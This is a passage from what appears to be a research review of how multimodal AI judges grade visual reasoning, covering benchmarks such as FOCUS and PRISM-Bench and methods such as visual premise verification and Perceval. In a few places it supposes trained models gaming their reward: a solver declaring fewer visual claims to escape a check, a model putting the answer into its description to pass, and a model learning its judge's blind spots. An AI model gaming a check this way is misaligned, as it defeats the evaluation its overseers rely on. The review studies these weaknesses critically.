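The missing image is probably not the main cause, since a judge can tell from the text alone when a response says the picture is unrelated to the question. But the judge is prompted to check whether the response says that it can't see an image, that there is no image or that it needs one. A response saying "this is a whiteboard, not a CT scan" does none of these, so a judge that follows the prompt closely may call it a mirage.

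In other cases the judge needs to know what the image showed. If a model simply describes a whiteboard, the description could be accurate or invented. Ahmed and colleagues don't count the description as a mirage if it matches the image, and a judge that sees only the response can't check whether it does.

Two people also labeled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts, and a third resolved their disagreements. Before the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline such questions, its mirage rate was 39.4% according to the human labels, 44.8% according to GPT-5.5 and 74.1% according to the text-only judge. Afterward, the figures were 11.8%, 13.9% and 14.5%. The trained model declined in fixed, easily recognized phrases. Training reduced the mirage rate by about 28 percentage points according to the human labels, but by about 60 according to the text-only judge. An unreliable judge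 can therefore exaggerate an improvement even if it ranks the two models correctly.

The two judges are different models with different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of removing visual information. The researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini with the captions, which removes the difference in model. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.79 with captions and 0.47 without. If empty or unintelligible responses count as mirages, this advantage disappears, and the figures are 0.63 with captions and 0.65 without.

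Ahmed and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the actual images instead of captions. On 12,000 responses to blank or wrong images, its verdicts matched those it gave with captions 97.9% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 95.5%, when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one. The captions were evidently good enough for this task, which mostly requires knowing what kind of picture the model received. They would be much less useful for grading perception steps, because twelve words will rarely include the detail being graded.

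### The missing test on single steps

None of these experiments has a judge grade human-labeled steps with and without the image. A search found no such test, though one may exist.

The closest result comes from *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks that start from an image. *Mr.LHDR* took the image away from the model answering the questions, Qwen3-VL-235B, and kept the judge the same. The model scored 39.3% for stating the required chain of evidence with the image and 26.9% without it. Its final answers were correct 7.8% of the time with the image and 3.9% without it. The image made a larger difference, in percentage points, to the intermediate statements than to the answers. If the same is true of judges, which it could be, experiments on whole answers would understate how much a judge relies on the image when it grades steps.

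Researchers could run the missing test by having a judge grade the same steps with and without the image, using existing labels such as those in MiCEval and ProJudgeBench. They should compare the judge's recall on visual errors, because these errors are too rare in ProJudgeBench to affect overall accuracy much.

Some visual errors can be found without the image, for example when a solution gives a triangle's angles as 90, 60 and 50 degrees, so a judge's recall on visual errors may stay above zero when the image is removed. To rule out such clues, researchers could borrow Zhang and colleagues' idea of editing the image so that the correct verdict changes, and have the judge grade the same step with both versions. A text-only judge gets the same input both times, so if it gives the same verdict each time, it is right in exactly half of the cases. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from the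 image.

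## What judges miss when errors are planted

Researchers can change the response instead of removing the image. They start with a good answer, replace a detail with something false, and check whether the judge reacts. Since they know where the mistake is, they can count misses without human raters having to agree on a score. They can also keep the rest of the answer the same to isolate the effect of that detail.

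The count is meaningful only if the planted errors are real errors. When a model edits an answer, the new statement may still be true, or it may be so absurd that any judge would reject it, so someone has to check the edits.

### The FOCUS benchmark

In April 2026, Khan and colleagues published FOCUS, which plants errors in text about images and in generated images. Only the text errors are relevant to reasoning steps. The finding that judges sometimes miss more than half of the errors comes from the generated images. For text, the highest miss rate was 47.6%.

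The researchers chose 600 images with questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question, and people reviewed the answers. Gemini then rewrote the answers to include specific types of error. In one answer, it changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries. In another, it placed a cardboard tiger behind the cereal boxes, although the tiger sticks out into the supermarket aisle.

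Some planted errors carry through the whole answer, as a real misreading would. One image shows a billboard with a city's goal of increasing its 20,000 active commuters by 25%. Gemini changed the goal to 20% and redid the arithmetic, so the altered answer gives 76,000 other commuters instead of 75,000. Every later step follows correctly from the false reading, so a judge can find the mistake only by checking the image.

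Annotators then compared each altered answer with its original. They kept 1,253 errors that should lower the score and rejected changes that were too obvious or made no sense. They also kept 473 changes, such as paraphrases, that should not lower the score.

Three of the error types in FOCUS, which account for 174 of the 1,253 errors, make the answer vaguer or less complete but not false. In one case, "orange tabby cat" becomes "feline". A judge that grades steps for visual faithfulness should accept such statements, so a judge that misses an error in FOCUS has not always accepted a false statement.

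### How often the judges missed the errors

Khan and colleagues tested four judges in three settings, with a different definition of a miss in each:

- **Single answer:** the judge scores the original and the altered answer separately. It misses the error if the score stays the same.
- **Pair:** the judge sees both answers. It misses the error if it doesn't choose the original as the better one. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped.
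- **Reference:** the judge scores the altered answer and has the original as a reference. It misses the error if it gives full marks.

The prompts also varied. Some added a scoring rubric or rules, some added a list of aspects to judge separately (such as visual grounding and completeness), and some added both. The table gives the percentage of errors the judges missed in text about images.

| Setting and prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
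|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Single answer, rubric | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Single answer, aspects | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Single answer, aspects and rubric | 27.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Pair, plain | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pair, rules | 13.3 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Pair, aspects | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Pair, aspects and rules | 11.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
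| Reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Judges missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors when they scored a single answer, and far fewer when they compared two answers. Gemini did best in every paired test. Claude did best on single answers with aspects and worst on single answers with a rubric alone.

When grading single answers, judges most often missed changes to visible details, such as objects, colors and positions, and changes to context or meaning, such as calling a kimono a sari, averaged over judges and prompts. They missed substantially fewer of both when comparing pairs of answers.

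The likely reason is that the two answers in a pair differ in only a few words, which shows the judge where to look. It only has to decide whether the berries are strawberries or raspberries. A judge that sees the raspberry answer alone has to check every detail, with no hint that the berries are the problem. A reference gives the same hint. When the reference was paraphrased, which makes the changed words harder to spot, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%.

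The single-answer results are the best guide to step grading, because a judge that grades one reasoning chain has no correct version to compare it with. Even when a judge compares several answers to the same question, the answers usually differ in many ways, so the differences no longer point to the error.

### Reactions to harmless changes

In the single-answer setting, any change in the score, even an increase, counts as detecting the error, so a judge with erratic scores would seem to detect many errors. The harmless changes help check for this, because a good judge should react to errors much more often than to paraphrases. The table shows how often each judge reacted, in percent, with the plain prompt and with a reference.

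| Judge | Single answer: errors | Single answer: harmless | Pair: errors | Pair: harmless | Reference: errors | Reference: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4 | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 78.2 | 73.9 |

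The differences are small. Claude changed its score for 58.4% of the errors and 56.9% of the harmless changes. The largest difference for any judge and prompt on text about images was 11.1 percentage points, for Gemini on single answers. These judges may still distinguish errors from harmless changes better than the figures suggest, because the paper doesn't report the size or direction of the score changes. A judge might take off two points for an error but raise or lower the score by only half a point for a paraphrase.

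The same comparison casts doubt on the benefit of listing aspects. A judge that scores several aspects has more chances to react to an error, because it misses the error only if all the relevant scores stay the same. With aspects, GPT-5.4 reacted to 71.8% of errors in single answers, up from 55.9%, but it also reacted to 71.6% of harmless changes, up from 52.2%.

The pair results are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define "reacting" to a harmless change. If it means choosing the original, as it does for errors, the judges preferred the original about as often when the other answer had no error as when it had one. They may have liked the original's wording better, or noticed small losses that the annotators considered harmless. If it means choosing either answer instead of declaring a tie, the judges may have split their choices between the two, and the pair results for errors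 would be much more impressive. Khan and colleagues conclude that judges tend to pick a winner even when both answers are equally good, but they still recommend comparing pairs.

### Reasoning and justifications

Khan and colleagues ran the judges at their highest reasoning setting, then reran one single-answer prompt and one pair prompt with less reasoning. More reasoning helped the judges score single answers but generally made them worse at comparing pairs. The researchers couldn't see the judges' reasoning, so they could only speculate about why. They recommend a moderate amount of reasoning, but grading steps is more like scoring a single answer than comparing a pair, so a higher setting may be worth its cost for that task.

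Judges sometimes named an error in their justifications without changing the score, but counting these cases as detections barely lowered the Gemini judge's miss rate. Even that small drop may be overstated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash checked only whether the justifications identified any mistake, so criticism of something other than the planted error would count.

### Gemini as author and judge

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers, planted the errors and served as a judge, which could give it two advantages. It may favor the style of its own originals, which would help it in pair comparisons. Gemini also had to read a detail correctly before deliberately changing it, so the planted errors probably concern details it can read, except where a human reviewer had corrected the original answer first.

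Gemini leads the next-best judge by only 0.3 to 2.8 points in pair comparisons, so its lead could come entirely from these advantages. But they don't explain the main result, because Gemini still missed over a quarter of the errors in single answers.

### Errors on images the judge can read

FOCUS doesn't show whether a judge missed an error because it misread the image or because it didn't use what it could see. Park, Choi and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They gave a judge two answers, one correct and one with altered visual details, and counted it as an error if the judge didn't rate the correct one higher. They also asked the judge the question about the image directly.

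If the judge also got the direct question wrong, the error counted as poor perception. If it got the question right but still chose wrongly, the error counted as "response anchoring", where the judge relied on what the answer said about the image instead of its own perception. All three judges in the table have 7 billion parameters.

| Judge | Correct | Error, direct question also wrong | Error, direct question right |
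|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B, trained on planted errors | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors fall in the last column. Zou and colleagues gave examples of judges choosing wrongly on questions they could answer themselves, and these figures give an idea of how common that is. The split is approximate because a model can guess the right answer without seeing the detail that matters. The split might also be different for large current models.

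The judges did better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could reject without checking the image. Both untrained judges recognized such answers more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual details were wrong.

### Training a judge on planted errors

Park and colleagues built about 3,000 training examples from an existing collection of model answers. They kept an answer only if it matched the known correct one. A strong model such as GPT-5 then listed visual details that mattered for the question but did not appear in its text, and wrote two false versions of the answer. For the museum chart, the three answers might look like this:

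- **Correct:** May stands at 50 and June at 45, so May was the busiest month.
- **Visual error:** May stands at 40 and June at 45, so June was the busiest month.
- **Visual and reasoning error:** May stands at 40 and June at 45, so April was the busiest month.

An automatic check discards any of these versions whose final answer is still right, but it doesn't establish that the altered detail contradicts the image. Every false version that remains therefore ends in a wrong answer, which a judge could detect by solving the problem itself. The training data contains no misreadings that leave the final answer correct, and only a check of the individual steps can catch those.

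During training, the judge ranks the three answers, and the correct order is the one above. The reward is the share of the three pairs that are in the right order, so a perfect ranking gets 1, a ranking with two neighboring answers swapped gets 2/3, and a complete reversal gets 0, as does a ranking in the wrong format. The judge produces five rankings for each example. The training method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each ranking's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the rankings that scored above average more likely.

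A judge can earn much of this reward without the image. A text-only judge could recognize the bad reasoning, rank that answer last, and order the other two at random. It would earn a reward of 1 half the time and 2/3 the other half, for an average of 5/6. Only the remaining 1/6 depends on telling 50 from 40.

Training still raised Flex-Judge-VL-7B's accuracy on visual errors from 76.6% to 85.7%. Most of the improvement came from cases where the judge could answer the question directly, in which its mistakes fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Training seems to have improved its use of visual information it could already extract, but may also have changed its answers to the direct questions, which would move cases between the columns.

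The judge improved much less at comparing pairs of real model answers, where its agreement with people rose from 62.3% to 64.5%, excluding ties. The test with planted errors presumably used the same kind of edits as the training data, so part of the nine-point gain on that test may come from recognizing those edits.

A comparison of training data also suggests that planted errors weren't the main source of the improvement on ordinary answers. The researchers trained the same judge on 10,000 examples of each type and measured the correlation between its scores and human scores. Training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on planted errors raised it to 0.458, or to 0.476 when the judge ranked all three answers at once. The researchers did not report how the judge trained on ordinary pairs did on planted errors.

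Training improved Park and colleagues' judge at scoring single answers, but it remained behind GPT-4o when both are measured by a plain average of their results on 14 datasets. The judge's average correlation rose from 0.303 to 0.350, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. Park and colleagues say that their judge matches GPT-4o, but the average of 0.466 they report for it appears to come from a different calculation.

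### Finding the first wrong step

FOCUS and the study by Park and colleagues both grade whole answers, whereas *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) plants errors in individual steps. It uses 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book, about folded paper, rotated shapes and similar patterns. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the book's solutions as numbered steps. The researchers then picked a step at random, and o3 rewrote it with one of 24 types of error and adjusted the later steps to fit. Annotators checked that the first wrong step was clear and that the solution was otherwise coherent.

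The judge receives the puzzle and the flawed solution and has to name the first wrong step. The table shows how often five of the 21 models succeeded and what share of the puzzles they solved themselves. Visual errors include missing an important cue and mislabeling a region of the image.

| Model | First wrong step found | Visual errors | Logical errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWork-R1V3-38B | 62.3% | 62.5% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
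| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0% | 42.4% | 67.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 54.2% | 49.5% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 47.9% | 53.5% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| NVILA-15B | 39.4% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 25.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and NVILA-15B were much better at locating logical errors than visual ones. GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better on visual errors, but judging from the percentages, there were only 144 visual errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. o3 located fewer than half of the errors, although it had written all of them.

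All five models found the wrong step more often than they solved the puzzle, which suggests that judges can often find the error from the text alone. In one published example of a missed visual cue, the corrupted step says that edges can be matched "even if their lengths differ slightly". A judge can reject this rule without looking at the puzzle. PRISM-Bench's visual category is therefore only a rough measure of how well a judge reads an image.

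Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often tell there is an error but can't locate it. In their analysis, models blamed correct earlier steps, or noticed a conspicuous contradiction near the end and overlooked the small visual omission that caused it. However, every solution in this test contains an error, so a judge never has to decide whether there is one. The results therefore don't show how often a judge would accept a flawed solution or reject a sound one.

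### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Tests with planted errors can underestimate how often a judge misses the errors a model makes on its own. A model planting an error can change any detail it can read, but natural misreadings are more likely to involve details that are hard to see, and the judge may have trouble with the same ones. Suppose a judge misses 20% of errors about easy details and 80% of errors about hard ones. If one detail in ten is hard and researchers plant errors evenly across details, the judge misses 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of the planted errors. If half of the natural errors concern hard details, it misses 50% of the natural errors.

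Planted errors also reveal little about misreadings that several models share, which are the most serious problem when one model grades another. If a model reads the May bar in a chart as 40 because a label hides the top of the bar, the judge may well read 40 too. A planted "40" is a wrong value that someone chose, so the judge has no particular reason to make the same mistake.

Other differences make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones. Khan and colleagues asked for subtle changes and removed the obvious ones, whereas a weak model may make an obvious mistake, such as describing a dog as a horse. A planted error also tends to be the only one in an answer, while a natural chain may contain several mistakes that contradict each other, giving the judge more chances to notice a problem. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so the miss rates in FOCUS could overstate or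 understate how often judges miss natural errors.

Grading whole answers also makes it uncertain whether a judge missed an error, because it may detect that the berries are wrong and still give the answer four points out of five. If it had to label the statement "There are 3 red raspberries in front of the baskets" separately, the rest of the answer could not offset the mistake. It would also have less text to check at once, so it would probably miss fewer errors than in FOCUS.

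Researchers could make planted errors more realistic by reusing misreadings that models have made. Datasets with human labels for each step, such as MiCEval, contain thousands of steps. Researchers could take a false count from one of these steps, insert it into a correct solution for the same image, and ask the judge to label the altered step. As in FOCUS, researchers would know the error in advance, but it would concern a detail that a model had misread.

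## Remedies that check visual claims separately

If judges miss misreadings because the response influences how they read the image, they should do better when another model reads the image without seeing the response. If the detail is too hard to make out, the other model will often get it wrong too, and a separate reading will help little. Trying remedies that separate the visual claims from the rest of the reasoning therefore also tests why judges make errors. BIRCH separated them only partly, because the judge could still see the answers while correcting them.

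### Matching claims to facts

Wang, Guan and colleagues keep the second reading apart from the response in a method they call explicit visual premise verification (March 2026). It works as follows:

1. The solver writes its solution in steps. For each step, it also states the fact it takes from the image, or "null" if it takes none.
2. A second model, the extractor, receives the image and the question but not the solution. It lists the visual facts needed to solve the problem and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. A fact can be a number, a relation (such as two parallel lines) or a structure (such as a cone on top of a cylinder).
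3. A matching program compares the solver's claims with these facts and gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1.
4. The support scores determine one reliability value for the whole solution, which scales the judge's scores for the visual steps.

In one published example, the question is where a graph is continuous but not differentiable. The solver places a sharp corner at x = −2, but the extractor places it at x = 1. The researchers' judge rejects the solver's step and the three that build on it, which matches the human labels.

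If the solver makes M claims with support scores p₁ to p_M, the reliability is a geometric mean:

r = exp[(1/M) × Σ log(ε + pⱼ)]

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a claim has no support. The next formula, called the gate, turns the reliability into a factor between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − τ)))

Here τ is the reliability at which the factor equals one half, and β sets how sharply the factor changes around that point. The judge scores each step from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). The method multiplies the scores of visual steps by α and leaves the other scores unchanged.

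Suppose a solver reads the bars of the museum chart as 30, 40 and 45 in three separate steps. The claims about April and June each have a support of 0.9, and the false claim about May has 0.05. With ε = 0.01, the reliability is (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.06)^(1/3), or about 0.37. An ordinary average of the three support scores would be 0.62, because one bad claim lowers an average much less than it lowers a geometric mean. With τ = 0.5 and β = 10, the factor is 1 / (1 + e^1.32), or 0.21, which reduces the score of a visual step that the judge gave 0.9 to about 0.19.

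A step that the judge scored −0.9 gets about −0.19. The gate shrinks both scores equally, so it moves a false claim's score toward zero instead of penalizing the claim. It also shrinks the scores for the correct readings of April and June, because the whole solution has a single reliability value. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving each step its own value.

Withholding judgment can help a bad solution when researchers use the scores to choose between solutions. Wang, Guan and colleagues rescale each step's score to between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean of all the scores. Suppose the museum solution has two more steps that don't use the image, and the judge gives 0.9 to every step except possibly the one about May.

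| Judge's score for the May step | Solution's score without the gate | Solution's score with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (false acceptance) | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| −0.9 (correct rejection) | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The gate lowers the solution's score if the judge missed the misreading, as intended, but raises the score if the judge caught it. The method therefore limits the damage from false acceptances but also weakens correct rejections.

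The example's ε of 0.01 is milder than the researchers' setting of 0.000001. In their method, a clear numerical claim that matches no fact has a support of exactly 0. If the May claim has a support of 0, the reliability falls to about 0.009 and a score of 0.9 shrinks to 0.007. If all other claims have a support of 0.9, a single unmatched claim pulls the reliability below 0.5 unless the solution contains at least 24 claims. One fact missing from the extractor's list can therefore cancel most of the judge's score for the visual steps.

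### What the matching lets through

The matching rule for numbers is lenient. A claim counts as supported if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed value. If a solver reads the May bar as 44 and the extractor correctly reads 50, the difference is 6/44, or 13.6%, so the claim passes. But the solver will then wrongly conclude that June, at 45, was the busiest month. Similarly, a claimed count of seven objects passes against a correct count of eight, because the difference is 1/7, or 14.3%.

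The rule for relations compares the type of relation and the words for the objects, but not the order of the objects. Under the published formula, the claim "the June bar is taller than the May bar" therefore gets full credit when compared with the fact that the May bar is taller than the June bar. The extractor's format has a field for direction, but the formula doesn't use it.

The method also relies on the solver to declare its visual claims. If the solver writes "null" for a step that uses the image, the gate does not apply to that step. Annotators checked 1,780 steps and found that solvers had failed to declare a visual claim for 5.9% of those that needed the image. For the smallest solver, InternVL2.5-8B, the rate was 10.6%. But nobody had trained these solvers to get high scores from the method. A solver trained for that could learn to declare fewer claims, since an undeclared misreading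 keeps its full score if the judge accepts it.

### Where the improvement comes from

Wang, Guan and colleagues added their method to six existing judges and tested them on VisualProcessBench. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points, overall and for two of the benchmark's five question sources, DynaMath (mathematics problems with figures) and MMMU (college exam questions).

| Judge | Overall | DynaMath | MMMU |
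|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +6.94 | +10.80 | +2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +2.80 | +4.44 | +0.82 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | +2.14 | +2.47 | +2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.51 | +2.85 | +1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | +1.04 | +3.32 | −2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.72 | +1.56 | −0.88 |

All six judges improved overall, but most only slightly. The average gain was 4.2 points on DynaMath and 0.7 on MMMU. The researchers trained the extractor only on problems with geometric figures and tables, so it may be less useful for the more varied pictures in MMMU.

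The gate probably had little to do with these gains. The six judges give each step either 1 or −1, and the paper counts a step as correct if its score is above zero. Because the gate multiplies the score by a positive number, it can't change whether a step is accepted. The judges also received the extracted facts in their prompts, and by the paper's formulas, those facts must be what changed their verdicts.

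The macro-F1 of the researchers' own judge varied between 66.7 and 67.5 when they changed the gate's threshold τ, although on this account the threshold shouldn't affect any verdict. The actual cutoff may not have been zero, or the runs may have differed for other reasons. It is also unclear where the solvers' lists of claims came from in this test, since other models wrote the solutions in VisualProcessBench before the method existed.

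The gate can matter when the judge chooses between solutions, because the size of the scores then affects the choice. With eight solutions per question from InternVL2.5-8B, the full method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 32.8% to 41.7%. Choosing the solution with the largest share of positive step scores raised it to 41.0%. The gate doesn't affect that share, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the gate.

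The extractor, which has only 7 billion parameters, was trained to list facts on 26,454 examples written by Qwen3-VL-235B, yet it improved the larger model's own grading by almost seven points. One explanation is that the larger model can read the relevant details but doesn't use them when it grades a finished solution, as Park and colleagues found for many errors by smaller judges.

But Qwen3-VL-235B also had the correct solution when it wrote the training examples. The solution showed which details mattered and may have corrected some of the model's misreadings, so the extractor may have learned to read figures better than Qwen3-VL-235B can unaided. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have Qwen3-VL-235B list the facts without seeing the solution, then grade the steps with its own list. If its grading improved just as much, the problem would be how it uses the image rather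 than what it can read.

### How good the facts have to be

Annotators compared the extracted facts with the image for 534 problems and found that 82.2% of the 3,936 facts were right. The average problem had 7.4 extracted facts, of which 1.3 were wrong. The extractor was least accurate on relations, with 73.8% right, compared with 83.2% of numbers and 88.7% of structures. It found 91.5% of the facts that the solutions needed.

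Like an error in reference notes, a wrong fact from the extractor can make the solver's matching misreading look right or a correct claim look wrong. The annotators measured how often the extractor was wrong, but not how often it made the same mistake as the solver.

Wang, Guan and colleagues changed the input of their own judge to find out how much it depends on the facts:

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
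| Image and facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption instead of the facts | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts only | 54.9 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.2 |
| Image and facts, with some facts deleted | 35.8 |

The list of facts raised the judge's score about four points more than an ordinary caption did. Shuffled facts led to a lower score than no facts, so the judge evidently used their content. In another test, the researchers replaced an increasing share of the facts with false ones, and the score of every judge they tested fell steadily.

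The last row is strange because deleting some of the facts lowered the judge's score by 32 points, while removing all of them lowered it by only 5. With the partial list, the judge scored worse than if it had passed every step. It may treat the list as complete and reject any true claim that is missing from it. If so, an incomplete list is worse than none, and the 8.5% of needed facts that the extractor misses matter more than their small share would lead one to expect.

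The table also compares the same judge's grading of human-labeled steps with and without the image, which the studies of whole answers don't do. When the judge was given no facts, its macro-F1 was 62.1 with the image and 48.2 without it. Guessing gets about 50, so removing the image apparently also left the judge unable to find errors in logic and arithmetic, which it could have found from the text. The judge was trained with images and may not work properly without one. The 14-point difference therefore doesn't show how many visual errors it finds by looking at the image.

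### Solving the problem from the description alone

In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) test visual claims without checking the image again. They have a model write what it sees in marked passages, separate from its reasoning. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then tries to solve the problem using the question and these passages. If it gets the right answer, the description passes.

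This avoids the risk that the checker misreads the image in the same way as the model that wrote the description. It requires the correct answers, so it is mainly useful for training, where they are known.

But a description can be false and still lead to the right answer. Suppose a figure shows a right triangle with a vertical side of 3 and a horizontal side of 4, and the question asks for the hypotenuse. If the model swaps the two sides, both statements are false, but the text-only model still calculates √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the description passes. It would also pass if the question asked for the area or perimeter. It would fail only if the positions mattered, as they do for the slope of the hypotenuse. Explicit visual premise verification could catch this mistake, because a claimed vertical side of 4 differs from an extracted value of 3 by 25%.

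The test catches a misreading only if the error changes the answer. If the model reads the May bar in the museum chart as 40, the text-only model will get the total and the busiest month wrong, so the description fails. But if the question is which month was the quietest, the answer is still April, and the description passes despite the misreading.

A marked passage can also contain the answer. In one published example, the question is which of four company logos does not appear in a set of slides. The passage states that AWS is missing and that this is the correct answer. The text-only model only has to copy it, so the passage would have passed even if the model that wrote it had guessed.

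A true description can also fail the test, either because it omits a detail the problem requires or because the text-only model makes a mistake. The test measures whether a description is useful for answering the question, not whether it matches the image.

The human check has the same limitation. Three annotators per case read 979 descriptions without seeing the images and decided whether each contained enough information to reach the correct answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's verdicts matched the majority's in 86.3% of cases (kappa 0.71). The model failed 90 of the 640 descriptions that people found sufficient and passed 44 of the 339 that they found insufficient. This is good agreement, but nobody checked whether the descriptions were true, so the annotators would also have called the description with the swapped sides sufficient.

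### Using the result as a reward

Wang, Xu and colleagues use this test to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question. A response gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another 0.3 if its description passes. The researchers subtract the average reward of the eight responses from each response's reward and train on the difference, as Park and colleagues did for their judge.

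Ordinarily, this result applies equally to every word of a response, so a correct description is penalized when the later reasoning goes wrong. The method therefore adjusts the result for descriptions in responses with a wrong final answer. Suppose the average reward is 0.8. A response with a wrong answer but a sufficient description gets a reward of 0.3, so its result is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Its description gets −0.4, a 20% smaller penalty. If the description is also insufficient, the reward is 0 and the result is −0.8, and the description gets −0.96, a 20% larger penalty.

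Removing the perception reward and this adjustment, while keeping the reward for correct answers, lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 79.7% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.3% on questions about infographics, and from 74.2% to 70.1% on HRBench, another test with high-resolution images. On three benchmarks that mainly test reasoning, it changed by less than one point. With the perception reward but without the adjustment, accuracy on V* was 83.1%, so each contributed about half of the difference.

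This pattern suggests the test measures something about perception, even though it accepts some false descriptions. If it had mainly rewarded better reasoning, the reasoning benchmarks should have improved too. But the benchmarks check only final answers, so they don't show whether the descriptions became more truthful or just included more of the details the questions ask about.

The description that swaps the triangle's sides earns the same extra 0.3 as the correct one, so the reward doesn't discourage the error on that question. Training is more likely to teach the model to put the answer in the description, because the text-only model can then pass the description more easily. The logo example may be a case of this, but one response isn't enough to tell.

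### A model that looks for false claims

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more direct approach. Its model, Perceval, is an image-aware judge that specializes in perception steps. It compares each statement a response makes about the image with the image itself and returns a list of the false ones.

Min and colleagues took most of the training questions from visual search tasks, in which a model must find a particular object in a large image. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times, and a strong model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the responses for false statements. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate these checks.

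The false statements in the training data are natural errors, unlike those that Park and colleagues planted to train their judge. But Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data, and the paper describes no human review of the labels. If Gemini misread a detail in the same way as Qwen2.5-VL, Perceval was trained to accept that misreading. Gemini is one of the better judges on VisualProcessBench, but its macro-F1 there is only 67, so many of its labels could be wrong.

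Min and colleagues don't report how often Perceval's verdicts are right. They measure only its effect on the models that use it, so readers can't tell how many false claims it misses or how many true ones it wrongly flags.

As a training reward, Perceval lowers the score of the individual words it flags. If a response has a score of A, the flagged words get A − 0.1 × |A| and the other words keep A. A flagged claim therefore gets 0.9 in a response that scores 1, and −1.1 in a response that scores −1. Training still makes a misreading in a successful response more likely, only slightly less so than the rest of the response. The penalty is very mild, but this also limits the damage when Perceval flags a true statement.

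The table compares ordinary training, which rewards only final answers, with training that adds Perceval. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 3B model, ordinary | With Perceval | 7B model, ordinary | With Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
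| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Most results improved slightly. V* has only 191 questions, so the gains there amount to six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because the researchers used Perceval only on perception questions and trained on mathematics in the ordinary way. They think better perception also helps with figures and charts, though this wouldn't explain why the larger model did slightly worse on ChartQA.

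When the penalty was tripled to 0.3, the smaller model scored 78.5% on V*, worse than with no penalty. Min and colleagues explain that Perceval flags whole phrases, so a strong penalty also hits harmless words such as articles and prepositions. False alarms could have the same effect, since a larger penalty does more harm each time Perceval flags a true statement. Without knowing how accurately Perceval detects errors, one can't tell which explanation is right.

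Perceval can also correct a response after training. When it flags a claim, the method cuts the response off before that claim, and the model continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, the smaller model reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% when it answered 16 times and took the most common answer, a difference of seven questions. These results are scored against an answer key, so at least some of Perceval's interventions must have helped. Cutting responses off at random points instead would show how much of the gain comes from finding the right claims and how much from trying again.

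### When a model learns what its judge misses

A judge's errors matter more in training than in a benchmark, because the model being trained learns from them. Random errors partly cancel out over many responses, but systematic ones don't. If a judge always misses false statements about color but catches false counts, training pushes the model to count more carefully but not to describe colors correctly.

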